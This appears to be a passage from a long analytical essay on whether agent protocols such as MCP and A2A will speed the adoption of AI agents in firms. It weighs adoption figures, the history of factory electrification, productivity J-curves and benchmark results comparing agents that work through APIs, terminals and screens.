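The middle term is the total cost of checking the work across all tasks. The number of providers involved in a task is k. Some checks apply to each provider separately, and the exponent γ describes how far firms can reuse them. If γ is below 1, doubling the number of providers less than doubles the cost of these checks. Other checks compare providers' records, for instance to confirm that the warehouse, the supplier and the bank all recorded the same refund. The fraction q is the share of a task's providers whose records must agree.

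The result depends heavily on q, the share of the providers' records that have to agree. With b and d at $1 and γ at 0.5, checking a task costs $2 with 4 providers and $4 with 16 if no records have to agree. If a quarter of the records have to agree, it costs $6 with 4 providers and $68 with 16. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect their model to work where agents mostly read information or make changes that are easy to undo. They expect it to fail for core financial ledgers and safety-critical control systems.

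Where it works, they predict an "hourglass" in which users see one interface generated to suit them, a thin layer of protocols sits in the middle, and many small specialist agents compete to do the work underneath. They expect small specialists to take work from large firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law and medicine. In more stable fields, including logistics and manufacturing, they think AI could make firms larger. They also warn that whoever runs the middle layer could control identity, routing or pricing and become a gatekeeper, a result similar to Rothschild's walled garden.

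The model makes two testable predictions. Adding one more provider should take about the same effort however many there already are, and the coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the system grows. Klein and Wieczorek leave the full test to future work. They report that the effort of connecting a new tool through MCP is often close to constant, but they cite only Anthropic's description of the protocol, which is not evidence of how much effort connecting a tool takes in practice.

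The model depends on several assumptions. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assert γ is below 1 without deriving it, and that they chose the equations for convenience. The number of connections grows in step with the number of providers only if new versions of the protocol remain compatible with old ones, and both MCP and A2A broke compatibility in 2026. They also state the condition for failure loosely. They say the advantage disappears if q grows in proportion to the number of providers, but q is a fraction and cannot rise above 1. Even at a constant q, checking costs would rise sharply if tasks came to involve more providers, as the $68 example shows. The model requires workflows that software can read, but Klein and Wieczorek say most company procedures exist only in people's memories, undocumented rules and habits of clicking through screens. They concede that their cost equation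 "remains a theoretical construct" until that changes.

### What the adoption figures count

The headline figure for MCP is the number of downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that programmers use to build clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky are both lead maintainers of the protocol. Their count covers SDKs for five programming languages, but some monthly data is missing for two of them.

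A download is one copy of a file fetched from a public registry. Automatic systems that build and test software often fetch a new copy on every run, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads. A server that answers a million calls may have needed only one download. A nearly eightfold rise in a year is good evidence that people are building much more, though not necessarily eight times as much. Download counts don't measure how much work agents do with the resulting software.

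A2A's adoption is usually measured by the number of organizations behind it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 "supporting" organizations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. It did not define support, so the count does not distinguish companies that only lent their names from heavy users. It also reported production use in several industries but gave no volumes. In August, when A2A moved to a new host, the figure was still "over 150".

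A system's documentation can also list operations that don't work. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. Its documentation listed about 204 operations that outside programs could request. With an ordinary access key, 29 worked fully, and another 15 needed special credentials or settings. Many of the rest returned "not found" errors.

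Tool calls are a better measure, since each one records an agent using a tool. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, relayed a post on the social network X reporting that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, after more than doubling in August alone. But the foundation did not give the January level. A January level of 10,000 calls a month would put the August figure at 980,000, which is tiny for a service of ChatGPT's size, while a level of 100 million would put it at 9.8 billion.

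The rise also has more than one possible cause. Over the same period, OpenAI was making connected tools easier to find in ChatGPT and extending its MCP support to tools that take actions. One request can trigger several calls, so the number of calls may have grown faster than the number of people or tasks behind them.

Other companies have published similar multiples. The hosting company Railway reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500 percent between July and August. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that tool calls at the database company Neon have risen by about 14 percent a week since August. At that rate, they would grow more than fivefold in 13 weeks, but the starting number is again missing.

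Resend, which sends email for software developers, did give an absolute number, over a million calls in a month. That is about 23 a minute, which is real business use but modest. The software-monitoring company Honeycomb gave a share, which is more useful. Its director of AI, Austin Parker, told Model Context Protocol that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries its customers run each month. Agents are therefore doing a substantial part of one kind of work, although Honeycomb's customers are programmers, who are likely to adopt early. The figure doesn't show whether agents replaced people's queries or added to them.

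### Software without cranes

The best reason to expect agent protocols to spread faster than containers did is that they are software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Ports needed cranes, yards and new ships before they could handle containers on a large scale. When MCP's maintainers published their July 2026 revision, development kits for four programming languages supported it the same day, as did the servers that the internet company Cloudflare runs for its customers.

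The argument is strongest for software that a vendor runs for all its customers over the internet. The vendor writes one server, and thousands of firms can switch it on the same day. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's public directory had more than 950 servers and that millions of people used them daily.

This view is weaker for systems that firms run themselves. Suppose the furniture maker tracks its stock with a custom program on a computer in the warehouse. No vendor will write a server for that program, so the company has to, perhaps with an AI's help. The AI application then has to reach the computer through the company's network defenses, and somebody has to decide whose agents may see the stock records and whose may change them.

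Software can shorten some of this. Anthropic offers "tunnels", still a research preview in July 2026, that connect Claude to servers inside a private network without exposing them to the public internet. People must still decide about permissions, which seems to be the slower part. Model Context Protocol reports, after a year of discussions with the people who build these connections, that authorization takes up most of their integration time.

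The case for speed is stronger because firms don't have to replace their old systems first. Klein and Wieczorek describe a firm that keeps its main customer or accounting database and swaps specialist agents in and out around it. The agents mostly read from the database, and any changes they propose go through a person or a set of rules. Letting agents write to it directly requires more safeguards, including approvals and a record of where each change came from.

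Nobody has a good count of how many private systems firms have opened to agents. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* notes that the public directories each list more than 20,000 servers but leave out the ones companies build for internal use. The true total could therefore be much higher, but the directories don't show how much of a typical firm's work an agent can reach.

The cost of opening these systems is also harder to share than the cost of a crane. Once a port had bought a crane, every ship that called there could use it, but the furniture maker's decisions about its stock records are of no use to other firms, which have to make their own.

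## The view that firms must be rebuilt first

Deciding which agents may see the furniture maker's stock records is a small example of complementary investment, meaning the equipment, reorganization, training and rules that a new technology needs before it pays. Some economists and computer scientists expect the pace of automation to depend on this investment, however cheap the connections become. The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists what has to change around a technology with uses across the economy, including plant, skills, forms of organization, legal property, regulation and "habits of mind". He thinks this typically takes decades, and warns that the gains are not assured because firms invest in arrangements they later abandon.

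### Motors in steam-age factories

David had made the case ten years earlier in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Businesses had been buying computers for years, yet national productivity figures showed almost no benefit. David argued that electricity had gone through the same phase. In 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the lightbulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Only 3 percent of homes had electric light.

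Factories of the time were built around the steam engine or the water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how a single engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of each floor, just under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

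The first electric motors replaced only the steam engine. A professor who visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the steam engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms. The owners now had cheap power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed. In the next arrangement, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Factories could do without the shafts only with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor.

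David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why this mattered so much. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and a single story high. Managers could place machines in the order the work moved through them, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. For about three decades, US manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labor and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

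Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait to electrify. They had already paid for their steam plants, which still worked, and replacing them was often unprofitable. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) checks parts of this story against records of individual North Carolina factories. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of cotton mills that used electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with those that didn't. The extra machinery and energy they used explained relatively little of the rise in output per worker, which fits David's emphasis on layout but doesn't prove it.

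Damron also found that corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise the money. Being near a hydropower plant helped too, but only within about 30 kilometers. Some of the delay therefore came from a shortage of finance and power lines. That may not apply to agents, which most firms can reach through an internet connection they already have.

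David and Wright also give electricity only part of the credit. Mass immigration from Europe ended during and after the First World War, and hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganize just as the new factories became practical. Britain electrified its factories later but faster, and had roughly caught up with the United States by the end of the 1930s. Yet its manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the war. David and Wright suspect that British workers' schooling and training suited the new factories less well. Wide use of a technology can have quite different effects in two countries, and David and Wright caution against using the electric motor's timetable to predict the computer's.

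### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also make a technology look worse than it is at first and better than it is later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) presents a formal model of this effect. Firms spend heavily on things like new procedures and training, which national statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity dips while firms build these uncounted assets and rises when they start to use them, so its graph looks like a J.

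Suppose the furniture maker has ten workers, who each make $100,000 worth of furniture a year. In the second year, two of them stop making furniture and instead clean up records and rewrite procedures so that agents can follow them. In the third year, the two go back to making furniture, and the new procedures raise the firm's output by 6 percent.

| Year | Furniture made | Value of reorganization work | Everything produced |
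|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 2, rebuilding | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 3, after | $1,060,000 | $0 | $1,060,000 |

A statistician who counts only furniture sees productivity fall by 20 percent and then rise by 32.5 percent. One who also counts the reorganization as output sees productivity stay flat and then rise by 6 percent. Even the 6 percent slightly overstates the gain in efficiency, because the firm now has a $200,000 asset that appears in no statistics. If wear and a normal return on that asset come to $40,000 a year, only $20,000 of the extra $60,000 comes from greater efficiency.

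Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to computer hardware and software in the United States. Using a model, they estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if the hidden investments that went with this technology were counted. They had to estimate these investments because the statistics had never recorded them directly.

The example assumes that the reorganization was worth its cost. If the new procedures turn out to be useless, the firm has lost $200,000 worth of furniture, and its second-year figures look exactly the same. Weak productivity numbers soon after firms adopt agents therefore can't show whether the firms are investing or wasting their time. The J-curve also doesn't specify when productivity will rise. Anyone who uses it to explain disappointing results needs other evidence of useful rebuilding, such as procedures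 that agents now follow without help.

The second-year loss is substantial for the furniture maker's owner. At $60,000 a year, the project takes more than three years to pay for itself, and the owner must decide before knowing whether the gain will be 6 percent or nothing.

### What free connections would save

A common protocol can reduce only part of the cost of putting agents to work. Let s be the share of the total that goes on connecting systems, and r the fraction of that share that the protocol removes:

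```text
new cost = old cost × (1 − s × r)
```

If connections become free, r is 1 and the total falls by s, which is the most it can fall. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only one part of it is sped up.

If a deployment costs $100,000 and s is 0.2, free connections bring the cost down to $80,000, and a budget of $1 million pays for 12 deployments instead of 10. If s is 0.7, the cost falls to $30,000 and the same budget pays for 33. A more realistic protocol that removes 80 percent of the connecting cost would reduce the total to $84,000 in the first case and $44,000 in the second.

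Much of the disagreement between this view and the hopeful one is about the size of s. The protocols' backers describe custom connections as the expensive part of the work, which implies a high s. People who expect a long rebuilding period think most of the money and time goes elsewhere. The size of s must also vary between firms. Connecting may be most of the job for a young company that rents all its software and keeps tidy records, but only a small part for a manufacturer with 30 years of half-documented systems.

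Some of the disagreement is about what counts as connecting. If it includes authorization, which MCP's maintainers found the most time-consuming part, then s is large, but r is small because people must still decide who may see what even with a protocol. If connecting means only writing the adapter, s is small and r is close to 1. Two people using these two definitions could give very different values of s and still agree on how much money a protocol saves.

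The limit applies only to the cost of a deployment. If many projects are close to breaking even, an s of 0.2 could still lead to many new deployments.

Electrification also shows how a cost share can understate possible savings. Damron cites an estimate by Devine that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of manufacturers' production costs. By the formula, even free power would have saved a factory in 1900 at most 3 percent, which was correct if the factory changed nothing else. But moving materials accounted for over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill, and electric motors allowed layouts that required less of that work. Cheap connections could similarly allow new ways of working, and the formula omits those gains. Firms would still have to reorganize to get them, so this objection partly supports the view that rebuilding comes first.

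### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to change society as earlier general technologies did, through a long series of decisions by people and institutions.

In a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters learn to use the products, and finally organizations and institutions adapt. Jotwell, a journal of law reviews, gives an example of the difference between innovation and diffusion. Building a legal research tool on a language model is innovation, while getting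 large numbers of law firms to adopt it is diffusion. In Narayanan's scheme, MCP mainly helps with products and makes early adoption easier. It does little for the last stage, in which a law firm might change how it bills clients or trains junior staff.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow economic effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing quickly, and even if AI improves its own design, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change how many people agree with them. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025.

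This makes their view hard to test against the many better models announced since they wrote. Their main claim would be wrong, however, if large, old organizations began to reorganize within a year or two of getting capable agents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Even the essay *AI is not normal technology*, which argues that they understate how far AI could change human life, grants that they make good points about slow adoption in fields where safety matters.

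Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that AI companies have started doing some of the complementary work themselves. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models into their operations. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes a prediction from this line of thinking of a larger change in business software, in which developers will sit down with each client and generate software for that company or team on the spot. The predicted change would take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI improves.

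They raise a more specific obstacle in a later paper with colleagues, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (reported in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose an agent settles 90 of every 100 invoice disputes correctly. If the ten failures all involve deliveries split between two boxes, the furniture maker can send those disputes to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. If the failures could be any of the hundred, the clerk may have to check all hundred. The accuracy is the same, but in the second case the firm saves much less labor and also needs a checking procedure.

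### Levie's account of large companies

Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, reaches a similar conclusion from talking to customers. He argued on a podcast in April 2026 that the rapid changes at technology companies would not soon spread to the rest of the economy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Tech is in turmoil—but the rest of corporate America isn't*). At a bank or an older manufacturer, he said, workflows are different, staff are less technical, data is more fragmented and systems are older. Lichtenberg adds that programmers can test whether an agent's code works, whereas an insurer may not discover that an agent has botched a claim until much later.

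Levie has an interest in this account because Box sells software that companies use to store and manage their documents, and a firm that decides to organize its scattered files before deploying agents is a possible customer. The description may still be right, and Levie presumably sees the inside of more large companies than most academics do. But it is one executive's impression, and it includes no estimate of how much the cleanup costs.

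On the same podcast, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, described any company with more than a thousand people, or more than ten years old, as a mass of things waiting to be integrated. His description seems to support a high s, and so common protocols, but much of the difficulty Lichtenberg describes is that access is informal. An employee who needs a file asks a colleague, who knows which of three folders is current and whom to ask for permission. Giving an agent access to all three folders through MCP doesn't settle which one it should use.

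Old systems may also last longer in offices than they did in factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of David's 1990 article, notes that a company's data and procedures don't physically wear out. A mill owner with a crumbling building eventually had to choose a new design, but a bank can keep patching a 40-year-old customer database indefinitely.

Pressure from managers can increase the use of AI to no effect. An employee at one large company told Levie that managers there judged staff by how much text they put through AI models, and that some staff responded by giving agents "useless tasks". The story is secondhand and the company unnamed, but it shows why a rising number of tool calls is weak evidence that a firm has changed how it works.

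Levie is hopeful about the longer term. The software company Salesforce has opened its whole platform to agents, which can now use its data and business rules without going through screens made for people. Levie thinks business software in general is heading this way. If other vendors follow, they will do some of the rebuilding once, instead of every customer doing it separately. But the undocumented knowledge of which folder is current would stay with the customer.

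### Whether agents can do the rebuilding

Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can help redesign the workplace where it is used. It could write an MCP server for the program on the furniture maker's warehouse computer. It could go through five years of invoices and find that the same hinge appears under three names. It could work out from old emails that the purchasing manager always approves disputes over $1,000, and draft a written procedure. Sinofsky's remark that AI "doesn't help to integrate anything" seems too strong, given how well agents now write code.

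The possible savings are large. *The real AI bottleneck isn't what you think* (2026), a CIO.com article, reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng now expects two engineers to do in a month what used to take fifteen engineers three months, or two person-months of work instead of 45. Ng was describing his own teams, who are skilled at using AI and largely choose what to build. Even so, a tenth of that improvement would make it much cheaper to clean up an old company's records.

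Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, also expects a faster transition than electricity's. In the lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Leigh notes that AI reaches individuals directly, with perhaps 800 million to a billion people using language models every week. Leigh thinks few people expect office work to take as long to reorganize as factories did. But Leigh also describes "weak links" models of production, in which the hardest remaining task limits total output, so even unlimited help with the easy tasks has a limited effect.

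The same thing happens to the cost of a deployment. Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 goes to connecting, $50,000 to cleaning data and rewriting procedures, and $30,000 to agreeing on permissions, contracts and responsibility. If agents and protocols together cut the first two by 90 percent, the total falls to $37,000. This saves far more than free connections alone could, and it weakens the case for expecting decades of delay. But reaching agreement now accounts for $30,000 of the remaining $37,000, or 81 percent.

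Some of those people have reasons to hold back. The clerk who knows the unwritten rules for disputes may not want to explain them to an agent that could take over the job. The manager may want more pay or staff if the agent leaves only the difficult cases. An agent can propose a new division of the work, but the people affected still have to bargain over it, as the dockworkers in Venezuela did when they refused to handle Grace Line's containers.

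Trust between companies also takes time. The hinge supplier may let the furniture maker's agent claim a $50 credit immediately, but want to see a year of honest claims before it allows $5,000. A better agent may make fewer false claims and still have to wait the full year. Somebody also has to be accountable when a claim is wrong. The agent can draft a contract that assigns the loss, but both companies have to sign it, and if they later disagree about what it means, a court may have to decide. In a regulated business such as insurance, the regulator may also require a named person to answer for decisions, however good the software is.

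New firms can avoid part of the problem. According to the online summary of David's article, the best electric factories appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and metal products, which were putting up new buildings anyway. A hinge supplier founded in 2026 would have no old database to clean and no existing staff to bargain with, so it could write its procedures for agents from the start and take customers from older rivals. It would still need customers who trusted its agent and a contract that covered mistakes.

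How long these agreements take depends largely on who has to make them. The owner of a small furniture company can decide in an afternoon that an agent may settle disputes of up to $200. At the other extreme, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

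## The view that capable agents need no common interface

A third view is that agents can work with a company's software without anyone preparing it first, although the hopeful and rebuilding views both assume that somebody must. Ports needed a standard corner fitting because a crane cannot adapt to a box with its fittings in a different place. But a clerk can find the total on an invoice in an unfamiliar layout and can usually find the complaints form on a website they have never visited. If an AI agent can do the same, the furniture maker doesn't have to wait for its hinge supplier to set up an MCP server or publish an agent card. The agent can read the PDF invoice, log in to the supplier's customer website and fill in the dispute form. Developers call this computer use, because the agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard made for people.

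### Translation instead of standards

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) gives two reasons why so many digital services remain unconnected. Connections are expensive to build and maintain, and a company with many users may not want them, because customers who can easily take their data elsewhere are more likely to leave.

Marro and Torr argue that agents weaken both barriers. Given descriptions of two data formats, a model can match the fields and write a program that converts one into the other. The program can then run repeatedly without the model, so most of the cost comes only once. If a company offers no connection for outside software, an agent can use the company's website as a customer would. Marro and Torr call the result "universal interoperability": any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through adapters that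 AI makes on demand.

In the earlier example, a standard replaced 10,000 links with 520 adapters. Cheap translation keeps all 10,000 links but lowers the cost of each. If an agent can write a link for $1 and a standard adapter costs $100, the links cost $10,000 in total and the adapters cost $52,000. If agents can also write adapters for $1, the standard is cheaper again, at $520, but the difference hardly matters at these prices.

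Marro and Torr's boldest claim is that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any computer interaction available to a person. They accept that using a screen is less efficient than sending requests directly, and some platforms are already trying to block agents. They also warn that an agent may omit a field or match the wrong ones without anybody noticing, and that firms will have to maintain a growing number of AI-written adapters. Customers might also trade dependence on one service for dependence on the company that makes their agent.

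They don't conclude that interfaces are unnecessary. They want websites to label a "Submit Order" button with the request it triggers, so that an agent can send the request directly. They also want agent software to support MCP and A2A, with adapters between them. They mainly argue that agents can start work before everyone agrees on a standard.

Choudary (2026), in *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation* (*Harvard Business Review*), applies a similar idea inside firms. He argues that AI can greatly reduce the "translation" costs that keep teams, tools and data from working together. The business interview series CXOTalk presents his related argument that automating each department separately can slow a business down, because the departments then move at different speeds and mistakes occur when work passes between them. At the furniture maker, the warehouse counts boxes, purchasing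 tracks orders and accounts tracks invoices. An agent that could translate between the three would save work even if no department changed its records.

An agent can translate between interfaces only if it can tell what their terms mean. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes a misleading setting in ERPNext, a program for managing orders, stock and accounts. The setting is called "so_required", for "sales order required". Setting it to 1 appears to block invoices that have no sales order, but it allows them. An agent that trusted the name would have done the opposite of what its user wanted. The paper's agent discovered what the setting does by trial and error and wrote itself a note.

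### The same tasks by different routes

That example comes from a large experiment on how agents should access business software. Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow, and one of the three systems they tested was the company's own software for running IT departments. The others were ERPNext and GitLab, which programmers use to manage their code. The 729 tasks included creating records, filtering lists and ordering equipment. After each attempt, a program checked whether the system's records had changed as requested.

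Agents running the same AI model tried the tasks through different interfaces. One had a catalog of specific MCP tools from a popular free server for each system. Another used a web browser. A third had a terminal (a window for typed commands) for sending requests to the system's application programming interface (API), the set of commands a program accepts from other programs. Bechard and colleagues later added an agent with no terminal and only one general tool, which could send any request to the API. They also tested a hybrid with both a terminal and a browser. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost of running the model, for two of the four models tested.

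| Route | Sonnet 4.6: success | Sonnet 4.6: cost per task | Opus 4.6: success | Opus 4.6: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog of MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |
| Terminal and browser | 72.0% | $1.94 | 81.4% | $2.22 |

The browser agent succeeded about as often as the terminal and API agents, which supports the view that agents can work with the interfaces people use. But it cost 22 times as much as the API agent with Sonnet 4.6 and 16 times as much with Opus 4.6, because the model had to process a large description or picture of the page at almost every step.

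The poor results for MCP tools are weak evidence against the protocol. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but none could order an item from the company's catalog or read a chart. Missing tools made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. An agent trying to order an iPad found the item but had no way to order it, so it filed a support ticket instead. On the tasks that were possible by every route, the tool agent's success rate with Sonnet 4.6 rose to 51.6 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the browser and 72.7 percent for the terminal. It still lagged because many tools let the agent fill in only a few of a record's fields.

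The single general tool closed nearly the whole gap, and an MCP server could offer a similar tool. The browser agent was already using MCP, since its clicks and keystrokes were 21 tools on an MCP server. The experiment therefore compares what the tools let an agent do, which is up to whoever writes the server.

The API could not do everything. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user. The terminal agent ran what looked like the right command and got a success message, but nothing had happened, because the function depends on information stored in the browser. The browser agent did it in two clicks. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Choosing the right agent for each task would have solved 89.1 percent of all ServiceNow tasks. The hybrid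 agent solved 72.1 percent, partly because it used the browser for jobs that needed only a few API requests. With Opus 4.6, it solved 83.0 percent.

Most of these tasks were simple and involved a single system, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The checks confirmed that the requested change had happened but did not rule out others, though a separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended changes.

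### How good agents have become at using screens

AI agents have quickly become better at using computers. On *OSWorld*, a 2024 set of 369 tasks in ordinary computer programs, the best agent initially scored below 12.2 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for people, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). An early OpenAI agent later reached 38.1 percent. On a different set of 343 tasks, *OpenComputer* (2026) reports success rates of 75.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 73.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both working through the screen.

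OSWorld scores overstate how well agents use screens. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15 percent of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the screen work in another 30 percent. About 10 percent of the tasks have serious errors. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes a harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To pass a task, an agent must meet all of its checkpoints, about 27 on average, and Epoch AI says even leading models score low. Sorting out the hinge dispute across email, the accounting program and a supplier's website is probably more like these tasks than like filling in one form.

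Bechard's browser and terminal agents had access to different operations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided this problem in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) by building software that offered the same operations through a screen and through an API. The same model's scores through the two routes were within four percentage points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and the screen score was higher on two. They also cite work by the company NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs. Their own tasks were unusual, such as finding a way through a 3D building and picking out moving objects in a video, so the result may not carry over to accounting software.

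Agents with similar success rates can take very different amounts of time. In the *OpenComputer* tests, Claude Code, which works through typed commands, averaged 141 seconds per task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked through the screen, averaged 288 and 622 seconds, though both completed more tasks. The agents did not all use the same model, so the interface may not explain the whole difference.

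On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that every command-line agent beat every screen agent and that the command-line agents took about half as many steps, averaging 10.7 per task. The 45 tasks, called the "CLI-Advantage Suite", were designed to favor typed commands. Even so, the screen agents did strikingly badly on tasks that crossed several apps, with none completing more than 11 percent of them. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* suggests that agents lose track of information when they see only one screenshot at a time.

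Web tasks still cost money to automate with newer models. *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026), a benchmark of 300 web tasks, reports model costs that work out to between $0.55 and $2.67 per task, depending on the agent and model. At the higher figure, handling 1,000 invoice disputes a month would cost the furniture maker $2,670.

### Tools that get in each other's way

A practical problem with MCP also weakens the case for a common format. Tools that work well separately can make an agent perform worse when it has all of them at once. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 study, names this problem and illustrates it with GitHub, a website where programmers store code. An agent may be able to reach GitHub through a browser, a terminal or an MCP server, and must choose among them at every step. If it switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the terminal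 stays on the old one. Logging in through MCP doesn't log it in through the browser.

Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers from two public directories. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. OpenAI advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 tools at a time, and Microsoft cites a finding that large collections of tools can reduce some models' performance by up to 85 percent.

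The survey also found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". If the furniture maker connects its invoices and its fabric samples to the same agent, a call to "search" could be ambiguous. Some agent software prevents this by adding the server's name to each tool's name, while other software reports an error. The prefix doesn't help the model choose between "web_search", "search_web" and "google_search", which may do nearly the same thing.

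Tools can also return more text than a model can handle. AI models read text in small pieces called tokens, which are unrelated to the access tokens that grant permission. The typical tool in the survey returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than many popular models could take in. Even a reply that fits can push out information the agent needs later.

Error messages were often unhelpful or mislabeled. An AI model examined 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors and judged that 3,536 of them described errors. One academic search tool told the agent to "retry with 0 or fewer IDs". All of these servers could exchange messages in the agreed format, but the format did not ensure that the messages were useful.

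Many popular servers require a login, so Microsoft could not test them fully, and the survey predates MCP's July 2026 revision. Later studies suggest that agents still have difficulty choosing tools. According to *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), even strong models used tools on only 36.3 percent of tasks in *OSWorld-MCP*, a version of OSWorld in which agents can call MCP tools as well as use the screen. *ToolCUA* (2026) notes that the benchmark's measure of tool use also gives credit for avoiding tools when clicking works better, so a low figure may not mean that agents overlooked them. The paper presents an agent, also called ToolCUA, trained to choose between clicking and calling tools. The agent completed 46.85 percent of the tasks, and its developers found that simply giving a screen agent MCP tools can make it worse.

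MCP's effect on cost is hard to determine. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had seven agent programs carry out the same six steps on a GitHub project, using five models. In thirteen matched comparisons, the MCP run used from 0.43 to 29 times as much text as the command-line run. The choice of agent program had a more consistent effect. Two simple programs that cannot use MCP completed every run and were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, even when those also used only the command line. Several agents did not use the interface they were told to use, so a study that doesn't check what its agents did may be comparing the wrong things.

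### What a better interface adds

The quality of an interface can decide whether an agent succeeds, at least with cheaper models, so a firm may need to do more than give its agent an API and a login. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave agents the same tasks on older and newer versions of six desktop programs, which the agents controlled by writing code. Both models tested did better with the newest version than with the oldest in all six programs. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33 to 65 percent. On one task, an agent using the old version failed after 33 turns and 662,000 tokens. With the new version, which had a single, clearly described command for the job, the agent succeeded in 11 turns and 36,000 tokens. Agents benefited from these improvements even though developers had made them for human users.

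Wu and colleagues also built a system that inspects a program and automatically creates commands for agents, keeping only those whose effects it can verify. Compared with the programs' own coding interfaces, the new commands raised the two models' success rates by 3.8 and 3.5 percentage points and reduced token use during the tasks by about 73 percent. Software can therefore build a good interface even if the vendor has not, which fits Marro and Torr's argument.

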